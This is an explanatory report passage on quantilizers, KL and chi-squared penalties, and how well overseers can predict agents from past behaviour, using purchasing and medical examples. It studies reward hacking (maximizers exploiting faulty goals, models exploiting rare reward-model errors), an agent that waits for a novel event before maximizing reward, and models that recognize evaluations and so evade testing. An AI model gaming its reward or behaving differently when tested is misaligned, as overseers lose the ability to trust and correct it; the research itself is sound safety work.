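SatisfIA's researchers tried rules for choosing well among the many actions a bounded goal allows, and some of those rules led back to extreme actions. Another view is that overseers rarely need to know which acceptable action an agent will take, as long as it almost never takes a harmful one. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits harmful actions in this way whether or not the goal is bounded, and the overseer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

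### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of its base distribution *D* over actions. It ranks the actions by expected score and, starting from the highest, adds them to a group until their total probability under *D* reaches *q*. It then picks an action *a* from this group with probability proportional to *D*(*a*).

The top fraction is measured by probability, not by the number of actions, so a plan that human buyers choose half the time takes up half of the distribution.

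The top group's probabilities add up to *q* under *D*, so the quantilizer divides each by *q* to make them add up to 1. If the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability, only the part above the cutoff counts. Actions below the cutoff get no probability. Writing *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*, we therefore have

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. At *q* = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions found in that distribution.

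This cap also limits harm. Suppose each action has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), which is never negative and which the goal leaves out. If the cost averages *k* under the base distribution, then for the quantilizer

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q* = *k*/*q*

With *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer causes on average at most ten times the hidden harm expected under the base distribution. The overseer doesn't have to find the harmful actions in advance, but does need reason to believe that ten times the usual harm would be tolerable.

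### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best possible rule under certain assumptions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem by dividing an agent's true performance into the score its goal measures and a hidden part that the goal leaves out. In its basic form, the theorem assumes that:

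- The hidden part is never positive, so an action can be worse than its score suggests but not better.
- The hidden losses average at most *k* under the base distribution.
- The designer knows nothing else about which actions carry the losses.

Suppose a rule takes one action *t* times as often as the base distribution does, and doesn't raise any other action's probability by a larger factor. In the worst case, all the hidden losses come from that action, so they average *k* under the base distribution and *tk* under the rule. To guarantee average losses of at most *k*/*q*, a rule must therefore take no action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. The highest-scoring rule within this limit takes the best actions 1/*q* times as often and never takes the rest, as a quantilizer does. A rule that takes an action absent from the base distribution has no guarantee, because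 that action's loss could be any size.

Carey shows that the case for quantilizing depends heavily on the first assumption. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, either maximizing or copying the base distribution has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only copying has any guarantee. Quantilizing therefore suits goals that overrate some actions, such as the profit goal, which overrates the plan that exploits the supplier's pricing error.

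### The purchasing agent at *q* = 0.1

In the purchasing example, human buyers choose each of the 1,000 plans equally often. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks one of the 100 most profitable plans at random, each with equal probability. The table compares it with the human-like buyer and the profit maximizer, assuming the plan with the pricing error costs the company $50,000 by damaging relations with the supplier.

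| | Human-like buyer | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the plan with the pricing error | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average hidden cost per order | $50 | $500 | $50,000 |
| Uncertainty about meeting the target | 0.97 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Uncertainty about the plan, if the overseer knows the ranking | 9.97 bits | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

The quantilizer is certain to meet the target because human buyers meet it on 40% of orders, so every plan in the top 10% meets it. But an overseer who knows the ranking can predict the maximizer's plan exactly, and has 6.64 bits of uncertainty about the quantilizer's. If that overseer wants to know the exact action, they should prefer the maximizer. The quantilizer's advantage is that the chance of the harmful plan is only 1% even if the overseer is wrong about the ranking or has missed the pricing error.

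Even with a limit on each order, the risk adds up over a year. With a 1% chance per order, the quantilizer chooses the plan with the pricing error an average of ten times in a thousand orders, and the chance that it never chooses it is less than one in 20,000. The company could probably survive ten damaged relationships with suppliers, but if one such plan could bankrupt it, a 1% chance per order would be far too high.

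### Forecasting from human habits

The cap also limits how much worse an overseer's forecasts can be if they treat the quantilizer as human. Carey doesn't give this result, but it follows directly. An overseer who uses the base distribution to forecast an action *a* has a surprise of −log₂ *D*(*a*), while the best possible forecast has a surprise of −log₂ *Q*(*a*). The difference is log₂(*Q*(*a*)/*D*(*a*)), which the cap keeps at or below log₂(1/*q*).

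For *q* = 0.1 this limit is 3.32 bits. In the purchasing example, the overseer who relies on human habits has a surprise of 9.97 bits. Of these, 6.64 bits are unavoidable randomness and 3.32 bits come from not knowing the ranking (figures are rounded). The same forecast has the same surprise for the maximizer, but knowing the ranking would remove all of it. The 3.32-bit limit holds for any goal, even one the overseer has never heard of.

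A quantilizer's predictability therefore depends largely on how predictable people are. Suppose human buyers choose their usual plan 99% of the time and each of ten unusual plans 0.1% of the time. Even if all ten unusual plans rank at the top, the quantilizer takes the usual plan 90% of the time. An overseer who forecasts from human habits averages 1.01 bits of surprise, compared with 0.80 for the best possible forecast. A maximizer would take one of the unusual plans every time, giving the same overseer 9.97 bits of surprise.

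The cap applies to whole classes of action as well as to single ones, so an overseer can count on rare behaviour staying fairly rare. If human buyers pay a bribe on one order in 100,000, the quantilizer does so on at most one in 10,000. There is no matching lower limit, so common good practices can disappear. Suppose human buyers skip checking the invoice on 5% of orders, and skipping it slightly raises the measured profit. The quantilizer could skip the check on half of its orders. If human buyers skipped it 10% of the time, the quantilizer might never check an invoice.

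### Ten orders in a row

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. Suppose human buyers independently give one order in ten to a small supplier, so the chance that it gets ten weekly orders in a row is one in ten billion. Suppose also that plans using this supplier are always the most profitable tenth. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses separately each week will then use the supplier every time. No single choice is more than ten times as likely as it was with human buyers, but the sequence is 10¹⁰ times as likely. If ten orders in a row would overwhelm the supplier, the quantilizer is certain to cause a harm that human buyers almost never cause.

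The remedy is to rank whole ten-week plans and pick from the top tenth. Any particular sequence then becomes at most ten times as likely, so the chance of ten orders in a row is at most one in a billion.

But the company gives up a lot of profit by choosing whole ten-week plans. Suppose each week's profit under human buying is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1,000. Choosing from the top tenth each week adds $17,550 on average over ten weeks, while choosing from the top tenth of ten-week plans adds only $5,550. If the harms from the ten orders simply add up, choosing each week separately still keeps average harm within ten times the human level, and the company can keep the extra profit. The overseer has to understand how the orders interact to know whether the harms simply add up.

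### Carey's three games

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a goal that measured the wrong thing. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills must reach a finish line, but the goal rewarded it for being as far right as possible. In Hopper, a simulated robot must move forward without falling, but the goal rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the goal was the game's own score, which players can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that Carey penalized in the true score.

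Carey used 901 human demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey ranked the demonstrations by their scores on the faulty goal and trained each quantilizer, a neural network, to imitate only a top fraction of them, ranging from the top half to the top 1%. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with an agent trained to maximize the faulty goal.

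The maximizers scored well on the faulty goals but badly on the true ones. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three environments. They clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, with *q* = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than it in the other two.

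Carey had expected quantilizing to work best in Video Pinball, the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. However, the networks only approximated a quantilizer, and they learned from a sample of human play that could be very small, since the top 1% of 380 demonstrations is only about four games. The experiments are stronger evidence for avoiding maximization of a faulty goal than for quantilizing instead of simply copying people. Carey measured the agents' performance, not how predictable they were.

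### Sampling from a language model

Language models make it easier to build something close to a quantilizer, because a model can supply the base distribution. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that a particular response appears among the *n* draws is at most *n* times its probability in a single draw, so best-of-10, like a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, can make a response at most ten times as likely.

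*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a gentler version that applies the formula for noisy choice to the *n* responses, so the best response is the most likely to be chosen but isn't certain to be.

Even so, the *Quantilization* entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, an online forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of risk-averse AI says how to train one is an open problem. Drawing ten short answers is easy, but drawing ten complete plans for a month of purchasing and judging them all before acting is much harder. The cap also gives little assurance unless people have good reason to trust the model that supplies the samples.

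### Penalties for leaving a base model

Developers of language models more often use a penalty than a cap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. They subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This divergence measures how much more surprised an observer would be, on average, by the trained model's responses if they used the original model to forecast them instead of the trained one.

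A quantilizer limits the extra surprise of every action, whereas this penalty limits only the average. Suppose a trained model copies the original 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time takes an action that the original takes one time in a million. That action is now about 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only 0.12 bits. A quantilizer with a limit of 0.12 bits could not make any action more than about 1.09 times as likely.

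*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this gap can make the penalty useless. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Whether the penalty prevents this depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore, a model can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence.

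For example, suppose that once in a trillion times, the original model gives a useless response that mistakenly earns a reward of 1,000,000. If training raises the frequency of that response to one in 100,000, the average reward rises by 10, and the trained model diverges from the original by about 0.0002 bits. The other 99,999 responses are no better than before. Someone using the original model to forecast the trained model would almost always do well, but would miss the only change that training made.

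Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that loosening it can then lead to arbitrarily high true quality. The two language reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but the original model was so unlikely to produce these that using the best one for just 1% of responses would have meant diverging from that model by about 19 bits. They caution that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice, and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

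Quantilizers don't avoid the problem entirely. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses at random among all actions with a reward above some threshold, as a quantilizer does once *q* has fixed the threshold. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, a high enough threshold leaves the agent's actions no better or worse, on average, than actions drawn from the base distribution.

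A bounded goal does help here, because one way to prevent this failure is to cap the reward for any single response, so that a rare response can't earn a million. But if only the *average* reward is capped, the model can approach the cap with a few extreme responses and copy the original the rest of the time.

### Measuring the distance differently

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) look for a better penalty. They call a goal a reasonable proxy if its scores correlate with true value in the situations that a base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a worse true result than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, cars' average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but the correlation breaks down when an agent tries to maximize speed.

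They recommend two changes to the usual penalty. The first is to compare the situations an agent gets into as well as its actions. A driver on a mountain road may differ from a careful one in a single turn of the wheel, but every situation after that turn is different. The second is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of *P*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) under the new policy *P*, minus 1. It averages the ratios instead of their logarithms, so large increases in probability count for much more. The model that made a one-in-a-million action 10,000 times as likely has a KL divergence of 0.12 bits but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. For a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, the chi-squared divergence can't exceed 9.

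Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if an agent's proxy score is high enough after subtracting a penalty for reaching different situations than the base policy, its true performance must also be better than the base policy's. They tested this penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback. It worked better than the usual penalty in all of these settings.

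The penalty should be weaker when the proxy correlates more strongly with true value. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength as σ√(1 − *r*²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy's scores under the base policy and *r* is their correlation with true value. At a correlation of 0.6 this is 0.8σ, and at 0.96 it is 0.28σ. Designers have to estimate the correlation, which is hard if they can't measure true value directly.

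Overseers may still find it easier to set limits on behaviour than to write down everything they value. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain to be safe for a very capable maximizer. The minimum is inversely proportional to the chance that an agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. Suppose true value has a maximum of 1, safety requires an average of 0.5, and optimizing an unrelated goal yields an average of 0.001 even if bad outcomes count as zero. The goal then needs about 4 million bits (half a megabyte) if the chance is one in a million, and about 500 gigabytes if it is one in a trillion.

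The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Real preferences are much more regular, which should reduce the information needed. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent kept close enough to a harmless base policy can improve on it with very little information about people's preferences. Their result does not establish how large the improvement is, and they acknowledge that such constraints limit how useful an AI system can be.

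### Bad examples and rare necessities

A common objection is that a quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. If human buyers often cause serious harm, a limit of ten times their average still allows serious harm. The average can also hide harm that is offset by benefits. Suppose one human plan in a thousand loses $1 million and another gains $1 million, and the goal measures neither effect. The average unmeasured effect is then zero. But a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could take the losing plan ten times as often as humans do and never take the winning one, for an average loss of $10,000 per order.

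MIRI acknowledges this problem and mentions a version of the design that has a low impact only within a specified domain. A company could restrict a purchasing agent to routine orders, where very large gains and losses are unlikely. This makes the base distribution easier to trust but leaves the agent fewer chances to do anything valuable.

The cap also limits actions that are rare but necessary. Suppose a supplier delivers contaminated stock, and only one human buyer in a thousand would notice and cancel everything. A maximizer with the right goal would cancel every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would cancel at most 1% of the time, even if cancelling was by far the best plan. Lowering *q* to 0.001 would let it cancel every time, but would also let it take any other plan that one buyer in a thousand would choose every time. The overseer could instead have the agent ask a person for help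 in unusual situations, if the agent can recognize them.

Some critics argue that a quantilizer amounts to a maximizer with a limit on how long its plans can be. If the base distribution consists of random computer programs, any particular program of *n* bits has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ then does roughly as well as a maximizer that can choose any program of up to *n* bits. For *q* of about one in a million, *n* is 20. If a short program could cause a catastrophe, quantilizing over random programs gives no more protection than limiting their length would.

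This objection is strong against base distributions of random actions, which need a tiny *q* to achieve anything useful. Almost all random movements of a robot's joints leave it twitching on the floor. The objection is much weaker if the base distribution comes from people who already do the job reasonably well, because then *q* can be large. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.25 is like a human imitator combined with a maximizer that controls only two bits, enough to choose the best of four attempts. At *q* = 0.1 the maximizer controls 3.32 bits, which is also the limit on the extra surprise from using human habits to predict the quantilizer.

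The cap also applies to delegation, which is one way a satisficer can end up maximizing. If human buyers hand one order in 10,000 to profit-maximizing software, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 hands over at most one in 1,000.

### When the base distribution is a learned imitation

All these limits are relative to the agent's base distribution, which in practice is usually a model trained on records of human behaviour. The model can give some probability to actions that people would never take. Suppose human buyers never pay bribes, but a model trained on their records gives bribery a 0.1% chance in an unfamiliar country, because nothing in the records rules it out. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could then pay a bribe on 1% of orders. This is within the limit of ten times the model's rate, even though the human rate is zero.

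*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that ideal statistical learning does not remove this problem. The paper considers an imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of how people behave, giving shorter programs more weight. For any program that has predicted people well so far, a second could make the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predict that people will start maximizing the agent's reward. Past data cannot count against the second program, because its predictions have matched the first's so far. If it is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth as much weight as the first.

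A reward-seeking agent can therefore wait for a new event and then maximize, at a total penalty of only about 20 bits over its lifetime. Both the event and the goal must be simple to describe, but Cohen and colleagues argue that the goal of maximizing reward usually is. More training data helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring. They note that developers of self-driving cars still encounter new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

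Real language models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, a language model released in 2023. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the agent exploited this. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and they consider the systems of that time too weak to show the full failure.

One proposal is to replace the imitator with a more cautious one that asks a person for help when it is unsure what people would do. In theory, penalizing departures from this imitator avoids the problem. But computing the imitator exactly is not feasible, and the researchers had no good approximation to test.

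## How much past behaviour reveals about new situations

An imitator can match people on every order they have placed and still act differently from them when something new happens. Overseers have a similar problem with any agent they have watched only in familiar conditions. Suppose a company has used a purchasing agent for a year and now wants to use it in another country. If the agent is a maximizer, the overseer might infer its goals and beliefs from the year's orders and use them to predict what it will do abroad. The overseer might expect a rule-following agent to keep following its rule.

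In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how well an overseer can predict a maximizer's behaviour in new situations from its past behaviour. They extend the result to agents that maximize only approximately.

### Weak and strong predictability

They assume the agent has a model of what causes what, and always takes the action with the highest expected score under that model. As with the intentional stance, the agent only has to act as if it had such a model. They also assume *grounding*, which means the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where the overseer watched it. This is plausible if the agent learned by trial and error in that setting. The overseer has unlimited records of the agent's circumstances, actions and scores, but can't see the model.

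An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new setting if the overseer can rule out at least one action, because some other action is better under every internal model that fits the records. It is *strongly predictable* if the overseer can rule out every action but one. For a purchasing agent with 1,000 plans, weak predictability might mean ruling out only one, which could still be enough if that plan is the dangerous one.

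### The medical AI

Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. The records show how often each treatment works:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40% | half | all |
| Level 0 | 60% | a third | a third |

Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system chooses B. Suppose a hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. B may not be the better choice for these patients, because hidden traits, such as a patient's attitude to fitness, might affect both their blood pressure and how they respond to treatment. The patients whom the second drug moves to level 1 might therefore respond differently from those who were already at that level.

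Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that both fit the records perfectly. Under one, A works for 20% of the patients on the second drug and B for 80%, so the system will choose B. Under the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so it will choose A. The overseer cannot tell which model the system has.

The system's *preference gap* is its estimate of the difference between the two success rates. We can find the gap's limits by splitting the patients into two groups. The 40% who were already at level 1 respond as before, so B works for all of them and A works for half, or 20% of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at level 1. In the worst case for B, A works for all of them and B for none. B then works for 40% of all patients and A for 80%, so B's advantage is −0.4. In the worst case for A, A works for 20% of all patients and B for everyone, so A's advantage is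 −0.8.

To rule out A, the overseer would need B's lowest possible advantage to be above zero, and to rule out B they would need the same for A. Neither is, so the system is not even weakly predictable. If a share *s* of the original patients were already at level 1, and A and B worked for fractions *a* and *b* of them, B's lowest possible advantage is

*s*(*b* − *a*) − (1 − *s*)

Even if B always worked for these patients and A never did, the overseer could rule out A only if more than half of the original patients were at level 1. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited records.

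These limits cover every model that fits the records, however unlikely, so they don't mean the overseer knows nothing. B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. An overseer who thought every value equally likely would give B a two-thirds chance, leaving 0.92 bits of uncertainty.

### Better and worse evidence

Watching the agent in several settings can tighten the limits but never loosen them, provided that its beliefs are accurate in each. Suppose a new clinic will fix both its patients' blood pressure and diet. Records from a hospital that fixed only blood pressure might show that B will work for at least 60% of the clinic's patients, and records from one that fixed only diet might show that A will work for at most 50%. Together these records rule out A, even if neither set does so alone.

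Knowing more about causes also helps the overseer predict the system's choice. If both know that no hidden trait affects both blood pressure and the response to treatment, then patients whom the drug moves to level 1 should respond like those already at that level. B would then work for everyone and A for half, so the system would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of this kind tightens the limits.

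The opposite case is an unspecified change. Suppose the system learns that something different will determine patients' blood pressure in a new hospital, but doesn't learn what it is. Bellot and colleagues prove that the overseer then can't rule out any action, whatever is in the records. The table gives the lowest possible advantages in this case and several others.

| Situation | B over A | A over B |
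|---|---|---|
| The second drug fixes blood pressure at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the system's beliefs about the original patients may be up to 10 percentage points out | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same, but the system's goal only roughly matches the recorded score | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No second drug, but 90% of the new patients are at level 1 for an unknown reason | −0.55 | −1 |
| An unspecified change in blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

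The overseer can't rule out either treatment in any of these cases. The last row may well describe a company sending its purchasing agent abroad, since the company often knows that suppliers there behave differently but not how.

### Agents that ignore small differences

If 80% of the original patients had been at level 1 instead of 40%, B's lowest possible advantage would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the overseer could be sure that a maximizer wouldn't choose A for patients on the second drug.

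An agent might reliably prefer one option to another only if it expects the first to score better by more than some amount λ. Bellot and colleagues show that an overseer can then rule out an action only if the lowest possible advantage of some alternative exceeds λ, instead of zero. If λ is 0.25, an advantage of 0.2 is no longer enough, and the agent might choose A. The table shows how many of the original patients must have been at level 1 for the overseer to rule out A.

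| λ | Share of original patients at level 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (a maximizer) | more than 67% |
| 0.1 | more than 73% |
| 0.25 | more than 83% |
| 0.5 | no share is enough |

With the same evidence, an overseer can rule out at most as many actions for an approximate maximizer as for an exact one, and sometimes fewer. This favours exact maximizers, but it follows almost directly from the definition, because an agent that ignores small differences has more options it might take. The result also doesn't cover how the agent chooses among those options. If the overseer knew the order in which the agent searches them, the agent would still be fully predictable.

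The result doesn't cover rule-followers, because they don't compare expected scores. A system with a fixed rule of giving everyone B will also give B to patients on the second drug, whichever treatment would score best under an internal model. But a maximizer that had settled on B for the original patients would leave the same records, so the overseer couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them treat those patients.

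Quantilizers aren't covered either, because their limits come from the base distribution. If human doctors give A to 2% of patients on the second drug, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 based on those doctors gives it to at most 20%. To calculate this limit, the overseer needs records of how doctors treat such patients, but doesn't need to know the quantilizer's beliefs.

A fixed threshold can sometimes make an agent easier to predict than a maximizer. Suppose a satisficer prescribes only treatments it expects to work for at least 90% of patients, and otherwise refers the patient to a doctor. In the original example, A can't work for more than 80% of patients on the second drug under any model that fits the records. The overseer can therefore be certain that the satisficer won't prescribe A, although a maximizer might. The overseer still can't tell whether the satisficer will prescribe B or refer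 the patient. With a threshold of 50%, this advantage disappears because the satisficer might accept either treatment.

### When the goal is uncertain too

So far the overseer has known what score the agent maximizes. Bellot and colleagues also consider a medical AI whose definition of a healthy patient only partly matches the one used in the records. If patients recorded as healthy also meet the AI's definition at least 90% of the time, the lowest possible advantages become −0.64 for B and −0.82 for A. If the overseer knows nothing about how the two definitions are related, both fall to −1.

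Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere. In one example, developers use an engineer's labels to train a system to judge whether code is correct. Every label is right, but the engineer would miss subtle faults in harder code. The system might learn to identify correct code or to predict what the engineer would say, and its behaviour in training wouldn't show which. The researchers prove that if the training method favours neither kind of agent, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is.

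Richens and Everitt worked on both papers, but the papers differ on what the earlier one, by Bellot and colleagues, covers. Friedl and colleagues write that it considers only substitute goals that stay correlated with the intended goal in new settings. Bellot and colleagues write that their example doesn't require knowing how the substitute and intended goals are related in those settings. In either case, the overseer has to assume some relationship between the recorded score and a score they can't see.

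Predicting an agent from its past behaviour is even harder if the overseer doesn't know how well the agent pursues its goal. Suppose a purchasing agent often buys from an expensive supplier. It might be trying to keep that supplier happy and doing it well, or trying to make a profit and doing it badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goal from its way of planning, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. An overseer who knows that the agent is a maximizer only has to work out its goal, but has to learn that it is a maximizer from something other than its behaviour.

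Noisy choices can also make a goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that they can reveal arbitrarily more about an agent's goal than perfectly rational ones. For example, the noisy agent with β = 10 took its second-best option 27% of the time and its third-best 0.5%. An overseer who knows β can work out from these frequencies how much more the agent values one option than the other. If a new setting offers only these two options, the overseer can predict that the agent will take the second-best 98% of the time.

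A maximizer would have taken the first option every time, so the overseer couldn't tell from its record which of the other two it prefers. If the first option is removed and the overseer thinks the other two are equally likely, the maximizer's next choice carries 1 bit of surprise. In this example, the maximizer is easier to predict while the first option is available, and the noisy agent is easier to predict once it is removed. The noisy agent's advantage shrinks if the overseer has seen the maximizer choose from many different sets of options.

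### Experimenting on the agent

An overseer who can experiment on an agent may learn much more than one who only watches. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, describes one method. Suppose an agent believes that treatment A cures 60% of all patients and that treatment B cures 90% of those with a hidden condition. To find out how well the agent thinks B works for everyone else, the overseer asks it to treat several groups of patients and tells it what share of each group has the condition. If the agent switches from A to B when the share reaches half, it must think the two treatments work equally well at that point. So 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5*x* = 0.6, and the agent must believe that B cures 30% of patients without the condition.

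In earlier work, Richens and Everitt proved that an overseer who repeats this under enough different changes can recover the agent's whole model of what affects its score. The recovered model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally, and becomes less accurate as the agent's choices get worse. The overseer has to know the agent's goal, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model, as Levine notes.

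*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals on request. Suppose an overseer wants to know how often a robot expects a sticky valve to open when it turns the handle. The overseer asks the robot to make the valve open either at most *k* times in 100 tries or more than *k* times, and to show by its first action which it is aiming for. If the robot switches from aiming for "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" as *k* rises past 30, it is acting as if the valve opens about 30% of the time.

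The recovered model is more accurate when the agent can complete longer sequences of steps and when it is closer to optimal. For an event with a 50% chance and goals of 51 steps, the model's estimate of that chance is guaranteed to be within 10 percentage points if the agent is optimal, and within 20 points if the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as an optimal one. Agents that pursue only immediate results may reveal nothing, even if they are optimal.

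Random choice makes the recovered model less accurate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that may randomize. For an event with a 50% chance, goals of 101 steps and an agent that succeeds at least 80% as often as an optimal one, allowing randomization raises the upper bound on the error from about 8 percentage points to 13. An agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal one may reveal nothing, because it can do that well by tossing a coin to choose between the two aims.

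These methods recover how the agent's surroundings change from one step to the next, which may not be enough to predict what the medical AI will do. Richens and colleagues point out that their model does not always determine which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. An agent can pursue many goals without knowing this, but which one is the cause matters when a drug changes one of the conditions directly.

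Experiments are also less useful if the agent can recognize them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if agents respond to signs of evaluation, a finite set of tests may fit several accounts of how they will behave when they don't see such signs. We can see why from the formula for the medical AI. If every record comes from a test, the share *s* of records from ordinary use is zero, and the lowest possible advantage of any action over another is −1.

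### How to test the theory

Experiments are needed to check whether real agents meet the theorems' assumptions. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. Even so, the recovered models became more accurate on average as the agents learned to complete longer goals.

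Other researchers have tried to infer what agents want and believe from their behaviour alone. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this in a simulator, where the inferences can be checked against the agents' actual goals and beliefs, and assumes agents take nearly the shortest path to their goals. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) used language-model agents that kept to assigned motivations and beliefs over thousands of decisions. One type of neural network could identify an agent's belief system from its behaviour only 24% of the time, and making the network larger didn't help. One reason may be that different motives can lead to the same act. An agent might help another out of generosity, to get a favour in return or to gain an ally.

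None of these experiments compares maximizers with more limited agents in a new setting. Researchers could test this by building a maximizer, an approximate maximizer, a satisficer, a quantilizer and a rule-follower, and giving them the same information about patients in a simulated clinic. Forecasters would study each agent's records and then predict its choices after the clinic introduced a second drug. The agent whose choices surprised them least on average, measured in bits, would be the easiest to predict. If the maximizer ever chose a treatment that the theory rules out, either its beliefs about the original patients were wrong or it wasn't maximizing.

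The researchers would also need to vary how many records the forecasters saw, because real overseers never have unlimited data. Levine lists the number of experiments needed to recover an agent's model as an open problem. He suggests starting with cases that have only two variables, where researchers can calculate every model that fits.

If the agents were language models, the researchers could also ask them beforehand what they would prescribe to patients on the second drug. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their theory, because a system might not do what it said it would.

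## Whether people predict limited or human-like machines better than optimal ones

The theorems about past behaviour assume an overseer who can work out every model that fits the records. Most real overseers are people who look at some of the records and guess. No theorem covers how well they guess, so researchers have to test it.

Many studies of people and machines measure something slightly different from how well people predict the machine. Suppose a manager works with a purchasing agent for a month. We could ask how often she correctly predicted its orders, how much money they made together, or whether she wants to keep it. She might like an agent she can't predict, or make money with one she dislikes. Correct prediction, success in working together and preference are separate measures, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

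### How closely chess engines match human moves

The largest body of data comes from chess and concerns how human-like an engine's play is. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) measured how often engines chose the human player's move in the same position. They used games from Lichess, a free chess website. For each of nine skill bands, rated 1100 to 1900, they took 10,000 games containing about 500,000 positions. They left out opening moves, which players often memorize, and moves made in a rush.

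The usual way to weaken a chess engine is to restrict how many moves ahead it searches, which is a form of limited effort. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the strongest version of Stockfish they tried matched the moves of even fairly weak players better than shallower versions did, although it plays far better than those players.

They also tested Leela, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself. Stopping its training early gives weaker versions. They then built Maia, an engine that has the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from players in one skill range. The table shows the best result for some of these engines. Search depth counts each player's moves separately.

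| Engine | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 move deep | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 5 moves deep | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, late in training | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

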